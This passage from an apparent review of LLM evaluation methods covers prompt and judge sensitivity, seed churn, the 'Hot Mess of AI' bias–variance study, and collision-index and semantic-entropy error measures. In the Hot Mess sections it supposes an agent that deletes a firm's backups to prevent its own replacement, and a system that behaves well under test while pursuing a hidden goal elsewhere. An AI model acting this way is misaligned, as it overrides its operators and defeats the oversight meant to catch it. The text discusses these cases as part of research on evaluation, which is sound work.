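A third explanation is that many studies used prompts that barely described the task, as Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. On ten models, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3% across the full ones. Full instructions didn't always help, and on one news classification task they did worse with every model. Adding two examples per class reduced sensitivity more reliably.

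Replacing a rigid program with a language model as judge may also just move the sensitivity from the program to the model. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 judge models and 880 items. Each model judged each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. The paper measures the effect of wording as a judge's agreement with itself across wordings minus its agreement with itself on identical prompts. If a judge repeats its verdict 97% of the time on identical prompts and 92% across wordings, rewording lowers its agreement by five points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and most of all when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

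This doesn't refute Hua and colleagues. Their judge had the easier task of comparing an answer with a known correct one, and they got similar results with a second judge model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) offers weaker evidence, because its comparison of two prompts used only ten questions and one of the prompts added step-by-step instructions. One judge kept the same majority choice under both prompts on eight of the questions, and another did so on seven.

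Bellibatlu and colleagues also had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, in part because one template reversed the question, so a judge that answered both versions correctly counted as inconsistent. Apparent sensitivity to prompts can come from a rewording that changes the question, as well as from how answers are marked.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Marking the same stored answers by program and by hand would show how much of the variation comes from the marking. Repeating each prompt would show how much comes from chance, which matters even at temperature zero. If people marked the answers, any variation that remained between prompts that were both full and equivalent would come from the model. If a language model marks the answers, its prompt needs a separate check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) keeps the two checks separate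 because rewording the tested model's prompt can reveal something about the model, while rewording the judge's prompt reveals something about the measuring instrument.

None of these studies did all of this on the same models. The evidence so far suggests that rigid scoring and minimal prompts explain most of the very large swings in average scores, but that individual answers do change. Romanou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since paraphrases barely moved the averages of seven of their eight models. The typos they tested differ from paraphrases because they damage the question itself, not just the instruction around it.

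### The same answer in another language

Translating a prompt is a larger change than paraphrasing it, and can alter a model's stated reasoning even when the answer stays correct. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 500 problems from each of three benchmarks in seven languages. For each pair of responses in which both answers were correct, they split the reasoning into steps and matched each step with the most similar one in the other language. On a scale where 0 corresponds to unrelated sentences and 1 to direct translations, average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Comparing whole responses gave higher similarities, from 0.77 to 0.86.

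The absolute scores depend on the software that compares sentences, so comparisons between scores are more informative. In a control with two of the models, the reasoning for two English paraphrases of a question was more alike than the reasoning in English and other languages on 272 of 337 questions. Bilingual readers rated 120 pairs of responses, and their ratings agreed moderately with the step-by-step score and not at all with the whole-response score. However, Sun and colleagues didn't repeat identical prompts at a nonzero temperature, so they can't tell how much of the difference is chance. Reviewers who check an agent's reasoning in several languages for a company may therefore be checking different arguments even when the answers match.

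### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explained why a good test score doesn't determine how a model will behave. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. (Pecher and colleagues use "underspecified" in a different sense, to describe prompts.) They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, then gave them stress tests, for example on altered images or particular groups of patients. In every field they examined, including medical imaging and language processing, models with equal scores on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests.

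Some faults are built into the training data. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Since those marks predict the diagnosis in the training data, retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. When the training process is underspecified, however, one version may have a fault that another lacks, so a safety test of one version is weaker evidence about the next. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to fine-tuning.

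Churn is the share of items on which two equally accurate versions differ. Suppose a firm retrains its refund model and both versions have 90% accuracy on 1,000 requests, so each gets 100 wrong. Churn in correctness is zero if they get the same 100 wrong, and 20% if their errors don't overlap, because the versions then differ on 200 requests. Independent errors would give 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Churn in correctness can reach twice the error rate when the error rate is at most 50%.

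Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned two models with ten seeds each on 12 language tasks. They retrained all of the roughly 350 million parameters in RoBERTa-large, an older model, but trained only a small set of added weights in Llama 3.2 3B. They report the share of matching predictions for each pair of seeds, and churn is one minus that share. The tasks in the table all have two possible answers, so when two seeds give different answers, one is right and the other is wrong.

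| Task | Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | RoBERTa-large | 92.0% | 0.1 | 4.4% |
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 2.8 | 19.6% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 68.7% | 1.6 | 14.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | RoBERTa-large | 83.1% | 7.4 | 13.2% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 72.5% | 1.6 | 18.9% |

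On the first task, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, yet two versions still disagreed on 4.4% of items. On the second task, the two models had almost the same accuracy but clearly different churn. The third task shows why churn should be corrected for accuracy. Llama's accuracy varied far less between seeds than RoBERTa's, but its churn was higher. Dividing each model's churn by the churn that independent errors would produce gives 0.47 for both, so Llama's lower accuracy accounts for the whole difference in churn.

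The training setup can matter as much as the task. Bui and colleagues used two benchmark collections that share one of the 12 tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa's standard deviation on that task was 1.5 points in one collection and 16.7 in the other, probably because the training settings differed.

Variation between seeds also affects claims about which training method is better. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that the best of many seeds did substantially better than a typical one, especially on small datasets. A researcher who tries twenty seeds for a new method and one for the old can therefore see an improvement that doesn't exist. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a model with only the seed changed produced variation about twice as large as the error bar evaluators usually quote. Some of the differences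 the researchers had been reporting between training methods were too small to detect against this variation.

### Precision, stability and use

Estimates of wording and seed effects are imprecise when they come from few prompts or seeds. If scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation estimated from ten seeds is typically off by about 24%, and one estimated from three seeds, the number used in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, is off by about 50%. Errica and colleagues found that even 30 versions of a prompt were too few to distinguish Llama 3's consistency on one dataset from that of a random classifier. Churn between a given pair of versions is easier to estimate because every item contributes. At 10% churn, 1,000 items give a standard error of about one percentage point.

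These measures provide information that accuracy alone does not, as the two Llama models in *SCORE* and the word-sense task show. However, comparisons between models with very different accuracy need a correction like the one above.

A model's sensitivity to wording depends on the task and the prompt. Mixtral's sensitivity on one task fell from 0.20 to 0.01 when the prompt described each class in detail. In *SCORE*, the accuracy of Yi-1.5 34B varied across prompts by 2 points on mathematics problems and by 7.6 points on exam questions. A sensitivity score from a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a model will be to the wording of a firm's own prompt, which the firm can test cheaply.

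None of these studies checked whether sensitive models fail more often after deployment. Rewriting the prompt for the date questions comes closest to showing a practical benefit, but Errica and colleagues tested the new prompt on the same ten questions that had suggested it. A firm deciding whether to replace one version of a model with another needs less of this evidence to use churn. It can run both versions on last month's refund requests, for example, and count the customers who would have received a different decision. Staff can then read those cases to see which version was right.

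## Whether errors are systematic or random

When a system gives a wrong answer, asking again helps only if the error was partly random. Statisticians split error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around their average. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this split to language models and called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They argue from their results that the failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

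### Splitting the error

Take a question with four options and write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let y be the correct answer and f the answer on one run. The Brier form measures the error of a run by adding up the squared differences between f and y, so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. (The Princeton study subtracted its squared gap from one, so there a high Brier score was good.) If m is the average of f over many runs, then

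average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − m‖² + average of ‖m − f‖²

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For a whole test,

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where both totals run over all the items.

Suppose a system picks the right option 80% of the time and one particular wrong option the other 20%. Its average answer is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), and the squared distance between that and the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the total error is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. That leaves a variance of 0.32 and an error-incoherence of 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80.

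| Behavior on a four-option question | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Right 80% of the time, all errors on one option | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right 80% of the time, errors spread over three options | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the wrong answers are alike, and their scores are nearly the same. A system's error-incoherence on an item is 1 − e(1 + c)/2, where e is its error rate on that item and c, the collision index, is the probability that two of its wrong answers are the same. When e is small, c has almost no effect. It matters most for a system that is always wrong, which scores 0 if it repeats one wrong answer and 0.33 if it spreads its answers evenly over three wrong ones.

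The measure separates systems A and B. A scores 0 if it repeats the same wrong answer each time it fails an item, and B scores between 0.80 and 0.87.

Hägele and colleagues mainly use another version, which suits models that state a probability for each option. The error of a run is −ln f(correct), where f(correct) is the probability that the run gave to the right option. To find the average answer m, they average the logarithms of each option's probabilities, convert the results back and rescale them to add up to 1. Then

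average of −ln f(correct) = −ln m(correct) + average of D(m‖f)

Here D(m‖f) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ m ln(m/f), which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. The first term on the right corresponds to the squared bias. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.5 on another. The average error is 0.40. The rescaled average gives the right option a probability of 0.75, so the bias term is 0.29, the variance is 0.11 and the error-incoherence is 0.28. The Brier form gives an error-incoherence of 0.31.

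The KL and Brier forms diverge when a system answers with just a letter. The options it didn't choose then have a probability of 0, which has no finite logarithm, so Hägele and colleagues replace the zeros with about 10⁻¹². Uniform guessing then scores 0.93 in the KL form, compared with 0.50 in the Brier form. If the zeros were replaced with 10⁻³ instead, the KL score would be 0.73. The size of a KL score for such answers therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. The trends are more reliable, since Hägele and colleagues found similar ones in both forms.

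Whether an error counts as random also depends on what is varied. In classical statistics, variance comes from retraining the model on new data or with a new seed, as in the studies of churn. Hägele and colleagues keep the weights fixed and average over sampling and, in some tests, over the choice of few-shot examples. They therefore count an error caused by an unlucky training seed as bias if the trained model repeats it. If the answer changes with the few-shot examples, they count that as variance, even if the model would always give the same answer to the same examples.

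### The experiments

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, all reasoning models from 2025. They ran each item at least 30 times. They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

| Setting | What the researchers scored | What varied between runs |
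|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, a general knowledge test | the chosen option, or the stated probability of each option | ten sets of few-shot examples, with three samples for each |
| SWE-bench, 500 repairs to real software | which automatic tests the repaired program passed | sampling |
| Safety questions, multiple choice | whether the answer matched the desired one | sampling |
| Safety questions, open-ended | a numerical representation of the answer's meaning | sampling |
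| Imitation optimizer | distance of the final point from the lowest point | starting point |

Two of these settings differ from the rest in what was measured. An open-ended safety question has no single correct text, so the researchers could measure the scatter of the answers but not their bias. The imitation optimizers ran at temperature zero, so a second run from the same starting point should follow the same path. Their "variance" therefore measures differences between starting points, not whether repeated runs agree.

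For the main experiment, the researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, divided them into equal groups and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA and with the number of actions the agent took on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. The results on the multiple-choice safety questions are weaker evidence than the others because the published plots leave out the question sets that showed no noticeable trend. The most striking example is a question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose this question because its variance was among the highest in the set.

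Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, and longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. One commenter on the study called the result trivial for this reason, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and so a larger share of variance. But more mistakes don't necessarily mean a larger share of variance. If a system's errors on an item all fall on one option, raising its error rate from 20% to 60% lowers its error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.40. For error-incoherence to rise with difficulty, errors must spread over more items or more options, and an experiment can test whether they do.

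To hold difficulty constant, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half but nearly the same accuracy. This is their best evidence that length helps predict error-incoherence even when difficulty is fixed. It doesn't establish that length is the cause. A model may go back and forth between answers on some runs, which could produce both the extra text and the scattered results.

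Another experiment in the same study supports this reading. The researchers increased the amount of reasoning in the several models that have a setting for it. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, meaning that the other models' errors became a little more systematic. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more room to notice and correct its mistakes.

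Research on related kinds of coherence gives mixed results. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven newer models for the probability of an event, and then separately for the probabilities from which it can be calculated. Longer reasoning was not associated with larger gaps between the stated and calculated probabilities, either across models or across rewordings of the same question. But in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), failed agents whose explanations contained more words of reasoning contradicted themselves more often. The contradiction rate was 0.43% in the quarter of explanations with the fewest such words and 1.54% in the next quarter. The first measure compares a model's answers to different questions and the second looks for contradictions within a single explanation, so neither is error-incoherence. Still, the findings count against any general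 claim that thinking longer makes models more, or less, coherent.

### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions. Length predicted error-incoherence better than size did. For questions of a given length, the Qwen3 models had almost the same error-incoherence at every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

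Part of the difference between easy and hard questions follows from how error-incoherence is defined. Suppose a small model fails a hard question 90% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. Its error-incoherence is 0.1. A larger model that fails only half the time scores 0.5, so error-incoherence rises even though performance has improved. Easy questions are at a later stage of the same process. Once a model gets most of them right on every run, its remaining errors may come from a few questions it consistently gets wrong, and error-incoherence falls.

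Mistakes in the answer key could add to the fall. Hägele and colleagues assume that there are none. A model that always answers a mislabeled question correctly is always marked wrong, which counts as bias. As the model's own errors disappear, these false errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

In the optimizer experiment, the models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They also cite a 2023 survey in which a few researchers ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey asked whether an entity's behavior fits a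 single consistent set of goals, which is different from whether its errors repeat.

### What averaging can remove

Averaging repeated answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini for every GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of E answers, with E up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. This result is mathematically guaranteed for independent samples, so it is more a check that the samples behaved as expected than a finding about the model. In the worked case above, with a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.02 and the total error from 0.40 to 0.10. Error-incoherence falls from 0.80 to 0.20, so the remaining errors are mostly systematic.

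The gain is smaller when the samples share a source of error. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the formula for m samples, each with variance V, whose random errors have a correlation of γ with one another:

error of the average = squared bias + γV + (1 − γ)V/m

Only the last term shrinks as m grows. If all the samples use the same few-shot examples, for instance, that choice affects every one of them. With V at 0.32 and γ at 0.25, a variance of 0.08 remains no matter how many samples an operator draws.

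*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) applied the same decomposition to language models that rank candidate answers. It found that variance fell steadily as the models used more computation on repeated judgments, but some bias remained. The paper suggests that this bias may include a preference for a model's own answers and for answers in a particular position.

Many agents can't use averaging because their actions take effect immediately. An operator can combine 16 answers to an exam question before using any of them, but an agent's first attempt may send a payment or delete a file.

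### From variance to industrial accidents

In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They contrast this with an AI that competently pursues a goal its makers never intended. Their case for expecting more of the former has four premises:

1. When models reason or act for longer, more of their error comes from variance.
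2. More capable systems will take on longer and harder tasks.
3. Making models larger doesn't reliably reduce the share of error that comes from variance.
4. Errors that vary from run to run do not serve a stable goal.

Hägele and colleagues limit their conclusion to goals that training did not instill. If developers reward the wrong thing, a capable model will learn to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect this kind of bias to dominate as other errors shrink, so they want more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted.

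There is good evidence that length correlates with variance in the models tested, and few would dispute that AI systems will be given longer tasks. The premise about size has less evidence behind it. The argument requires only that size alone won't remove the variance, and the Qwen3 results at fixed length support this, but they cover only one family of models, with up to 32 billion parameters.

Hägele and colleagues also offer a reason to expect the pattern to continue, which is that small deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports evidence of this in agents from 11 model families. On tasks that the agents sometimes completed and sometimes failed, failures tended to come from gradual drift away from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs shared, and seldom from a single early mistake. The study assumes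 that runs differ purely by chance.

The "Hot Mess" paper's other theoretical argument is weaker. It is that systems that optimize a fixed goal make up an extremely small fraction of all systems whose state changes over time. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the most detailed criticism of the study, objects that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training routinely produces those.

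The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which none of the experiments test. Whether a system repeats an error is a separate question from whether it has a purpose in making it. Suppose an agent deletes a firm's backups in 5% of runs, each time to prevent its own replacement, and does its job properly in the other 95%. With pass-or-fail marks, its error-incoherence on that task is 0.95, although every failure serves the same goal. Conversely, a model with no hidden goal has an error-incoherence of 0 on a chemistry question if it always gives the same wrong answer.

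### Objections and replies

*The Hot Mess of AI* originally called its measure "incoherence", which most people would take to mean muddled reasoning or conflicting aims, and many readers objected to the word. In the discussion below the essay, one of the study's authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript resemble each other, neither of which the study measured. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the ICLR website still uses the old word. The proposed name is also ambiguous, because "error consistency" already refers to agreement between two systems.

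The same author conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for AI far beyond human ability. The blog post originally called the results "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, but now calls them "a piece of evidence". It also describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Another objection is that a ratio doesn't measure the absolute amount of bias. Suppose one system has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18, while another has 0.01 of each. The first has an error-incoherence of 0.9 and the second has 0.5, yet the first makes twice as much systematic error. The bias itself is a better measure for anyone worried about systematic failures. The essay uses the example of a model with a tiny bias and a variance a thousand times larger to question why a high score should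 be reassuring. In the study's defense, a tiny bias is reassuring, at least for the behavior under test, but the ratio adds nothing to that reassurance.

The essay also distinguishes inability from propensity. The smallest imitation optimizers had a large bias because they lost the path and got stuck, which shows a lack of skill rather than a preference for another destination. The fall in bias with size therefore shows growing competence, but not whether a competent system would pursue the right goal. The distinction also applies to GPQA and MMLU, where a consistent error usually means missing knowledge. The safety questions come closer to measuring propensity, but they record a model's answers about itself. A system that behaved well under test and pursued its own goal elsewhere would show neither bias nor variance on those questions.

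David Johnston, a commenter who defended the study, offered the best argument for its relevance. If training tends to produce highly capable systems with the wrong goal, their failures should be consistent, because such a system would usually know which action served its goal best and would take it every time. Failures that vary from run to run are therefore evidence against this account of how training goes wrong. Johnston didn't know how strong the evidence was, and said that a well-calibrated summary would call it extremely weak. And if the tested models, which date from 2025, could not yet pursue a hidden goal competently over many steps, their inconsistent errors on exam questions are little evidence about systems that can.

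A further comment was that randomness can be the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and a good creative writer doesn't write the same story twice. This matters little for most of the study's results, because the scoring measures only success. On SWE-bench, for example, two different repairs that pass the same tests add nothing to the variance. It matters more for the open-ended safety questions, where two equally acceptable answers count as scatter if their meanings differ.

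### What the ratio adds to accuracy and consistency

For pass-or-fail marks, error-incoherence is closely related to adjusted consistency, the share of total variance that comes from differences between items:

error-incoherence = accuracy × (1 − adjusted consistency)

Error-incoherence can therefore never exceed accuracy, and a more accurate model can look more incoherent without being less consistent. In the Princeton results on GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a slightly higher adjusted consistency than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its much higher accuracy gave it an error-incoherence of 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the older model. Adjusted consistency is the better choice for comparing models with different accuracies.

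Two systems with the same average error can differ in how much of that error is persistent and how much is random. In Potash's study, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between their direct and calculated probabilities, 0.26 in log-odds. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to estimate the part of the gap that persisted across wordings, which was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over several wordings should therefore help GLM more, although the 95% intervals for these estimates overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini).

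Measuring error-incoherence precisely takes many runs. Running each of 500 SWE-bench tasks 30 times means 15,000 runs per model. Hägele and colleagues took 100 samples per GPQA question from o3-mini and found that the averages over all questions stabilized at about 30 samples, though the values for single questions did not necessarily do so. The ratio also becomes less certain as models improve. A system with 99% accuracy on 200 questions makes about two errors per run, so a few questions can determine the result.

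Error-incoherence rose with length across several models and tasks, which is the study's strongest evidence that the pattern is stable. The level of error-incoherence generalizes less well because it depends on the kinds of failure a task provokes. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyze data, ran every task three times. When an agent made a data-analysis error at least once, it made that kind of error on all three runs 51.9% of the time. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning errors and 8.3% for tool-use errors. Changing an agent's tools could therefore change its error-incoherence even if the model stays the same. The measure can also miss important differences between models. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models' wrong answers concentrate more on a single option, but this barely affects error-incoherence when a model is usually right.

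Nobody has yet compared error-incoherence with the failures of systems in use. By definition, its Brier form gives the share of squared error that an operator could remove by averaging independent runs. With a score of 0.8, averaging enough runs would remove up to 80% of the squared error, compared with 20% for a score of 0.2. An operator can use this to decide whether extra runs are worthwhile, if the system can make several attempts before anyone acts on one of them.

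## Whether a system's wrong answers are alike

Error-incoherence is nearly the same whether a usually correct system repeats one wrong answer or gives a different one each time. The difference matters to an operator who relies on majority voting. A system that is right only 40% of the time will usually lose a majority vote if its errors are all the same answer. If the errors split evenly over three answers, each gets only 20% of the votes on average, so the correct answer leads. With five votes and ties broken at random, the correct answer wins 31.7% of the time when the errors agree and 50.9% when they are split. In the split case, its chance of winning approaches 100% as more votes are added.

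### The collision index

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this property with the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to an item match. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the answer a, then

collision index = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Five wrong samples form ten pairs. If they split three and two, three pairs match in the larger group and one in the smaller, so the index is 0.4. It is 1 when all the wrong samples agree and 0 when no two do. Items with fewer than two wrong samples have no index, and the score for a test is the average over the rest.

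The collision index limits when voting can pick the correct answer. Let e be the error rate on an item and c the true collision index, the sum of each wrong answer's squared share of the errors. The most common wrong answer makes up between c and √c of the errors. With enough samples, the correct answer wins the vote if 1 − e is greater than e√c and loses if 1 − e is less than ec. If a system is right 40% of the time on an item, the correct answer therefore wins when c is below 0.44 and loses when c is above 0.67. Between those values, the result depends on how the errors are spread across the wrong answers.

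### Deciding which answers match

Counting matches is easy when the answers are letters or numbers. For free-text answers, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing.

| Method | Two answers match if | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the text is the same after tidying | separates "Paris" from "It's Paris" |
| Mutual entailment | each implies the other, according to a language model | separates answers when one adds detail |
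| Embeddings | numerical representations of their meaning are close | merges sentences that differ only in the key fact |
| Judge model | a language model rules that they give the same answer | separates long refusals worded differently |

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone implies nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies that Paris is the capital of France. The method failed on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, where it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" because the year doesn't imply the full date. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a worse case, in which several samples correctly named Canberra as Australia's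 capital but added invented details. Since the short answers didn't imply those details, the samples seemed to disagree almost completely. Extracting the short answer from each sample before comparing them solved the problem.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual tools for comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. Entailment models gave pairs of correct answers with very different lengths an average score of only 0.29. A general embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs made up of a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that embeddings measure similarity, which is only a proxy for having the same meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) tries to make similarity match meaning more closely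 by attaching the question to each answer and choosing an embedding model trained to separate sentences with different meanings.

Hoche and colleagues instead trained an embedding model to compare answers, using sampled answers to factual questions. They trained it to place two correct answers to a question close together and a correct and a wrong answer far apart. Using this model raised the average AUROC for detecting errors to 0.76, from 0.68 for the best existing method. However, the training examples never paired two wrong answers, which is the comparison the collision index requires.

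Judge models are about 94% accurate on short factual answers, according to audits cited in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026). But when *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact match with a small entailment model on two sets of short factual questions, the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In a check of 200 pairs the entailment model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Wrong merges raise the collision index and wrong splits lower it, so anyone who reports the index for free text should check some pairs by hand.

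### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues grouped answers to detect errors without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of group g. The simplest version uses the group's share of the samples. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if they all differ.

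Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and are now several generations old.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The researchers said the measure does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

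Semantic entropy and the collision index can also support different conclusions. If half of a system's samples are correct and the other half share one wrong answer, the entropy is 0.69, which correctly indicates uncertainty, but the collision index is 1 because all the wrong answers are the same.

### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy is bound to miss. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched its meaning.

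They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

The definition of a self-consistent error is strict because all 15 samples must match. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time will produce 15 matching samples only 46% of the time. The entailment model can also exclude an error by mistakenly judging one matching answer to be different. The counts therefore probably understate how often models strongly favor one wrong answer. A study with fewer samples or a lower temperature would find more self-consistent errors in the same models.

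On self-consistent errors, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both question sets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. This is largely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. If the same samples are used to define the errors and compute the entropy, every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0. No correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5.

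Results for detectors that don't rely on agreement are more informative. Tan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether its own answers to the science questions were true. The AUROC was 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, scored 0.92 and 0.79. Adding a probe of a second model that had read the same answer raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87. A second model can help because it may not share the error. Llama 3.1 70B made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one.

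### Reasoning on and off

Reasoning models differ from other models in their training data, size and much else, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what reasoning itself does to errors. Althoubi avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so that only a setting changes and the weights stay the same. Althoubi also tested four other models and collected 74,944 samples in total, eight for each of 1,171 problems in each configuration. Three of the five benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers, and the other two are multiple choice.

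| Collision index | Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | Qwen3 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice tests, it used the same options either way, but with reasoning it concentrated more of its wrong answers on one of them. A habit of favoring certain letters can't easily explain the change, since the weights and the prompt were the same.

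Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two settings had errors on different problems. To check whether this explained the result, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both settings produced at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems. Most of the nine differences were too uncertain to be convincing individually, so the evidence is their consistent direction, and all nine come from one model family. As with error-incoherence, mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of the result, since a model that reasons better will more reliably repeat the true answer to a mislabeled question, and that answer is marked wrong.

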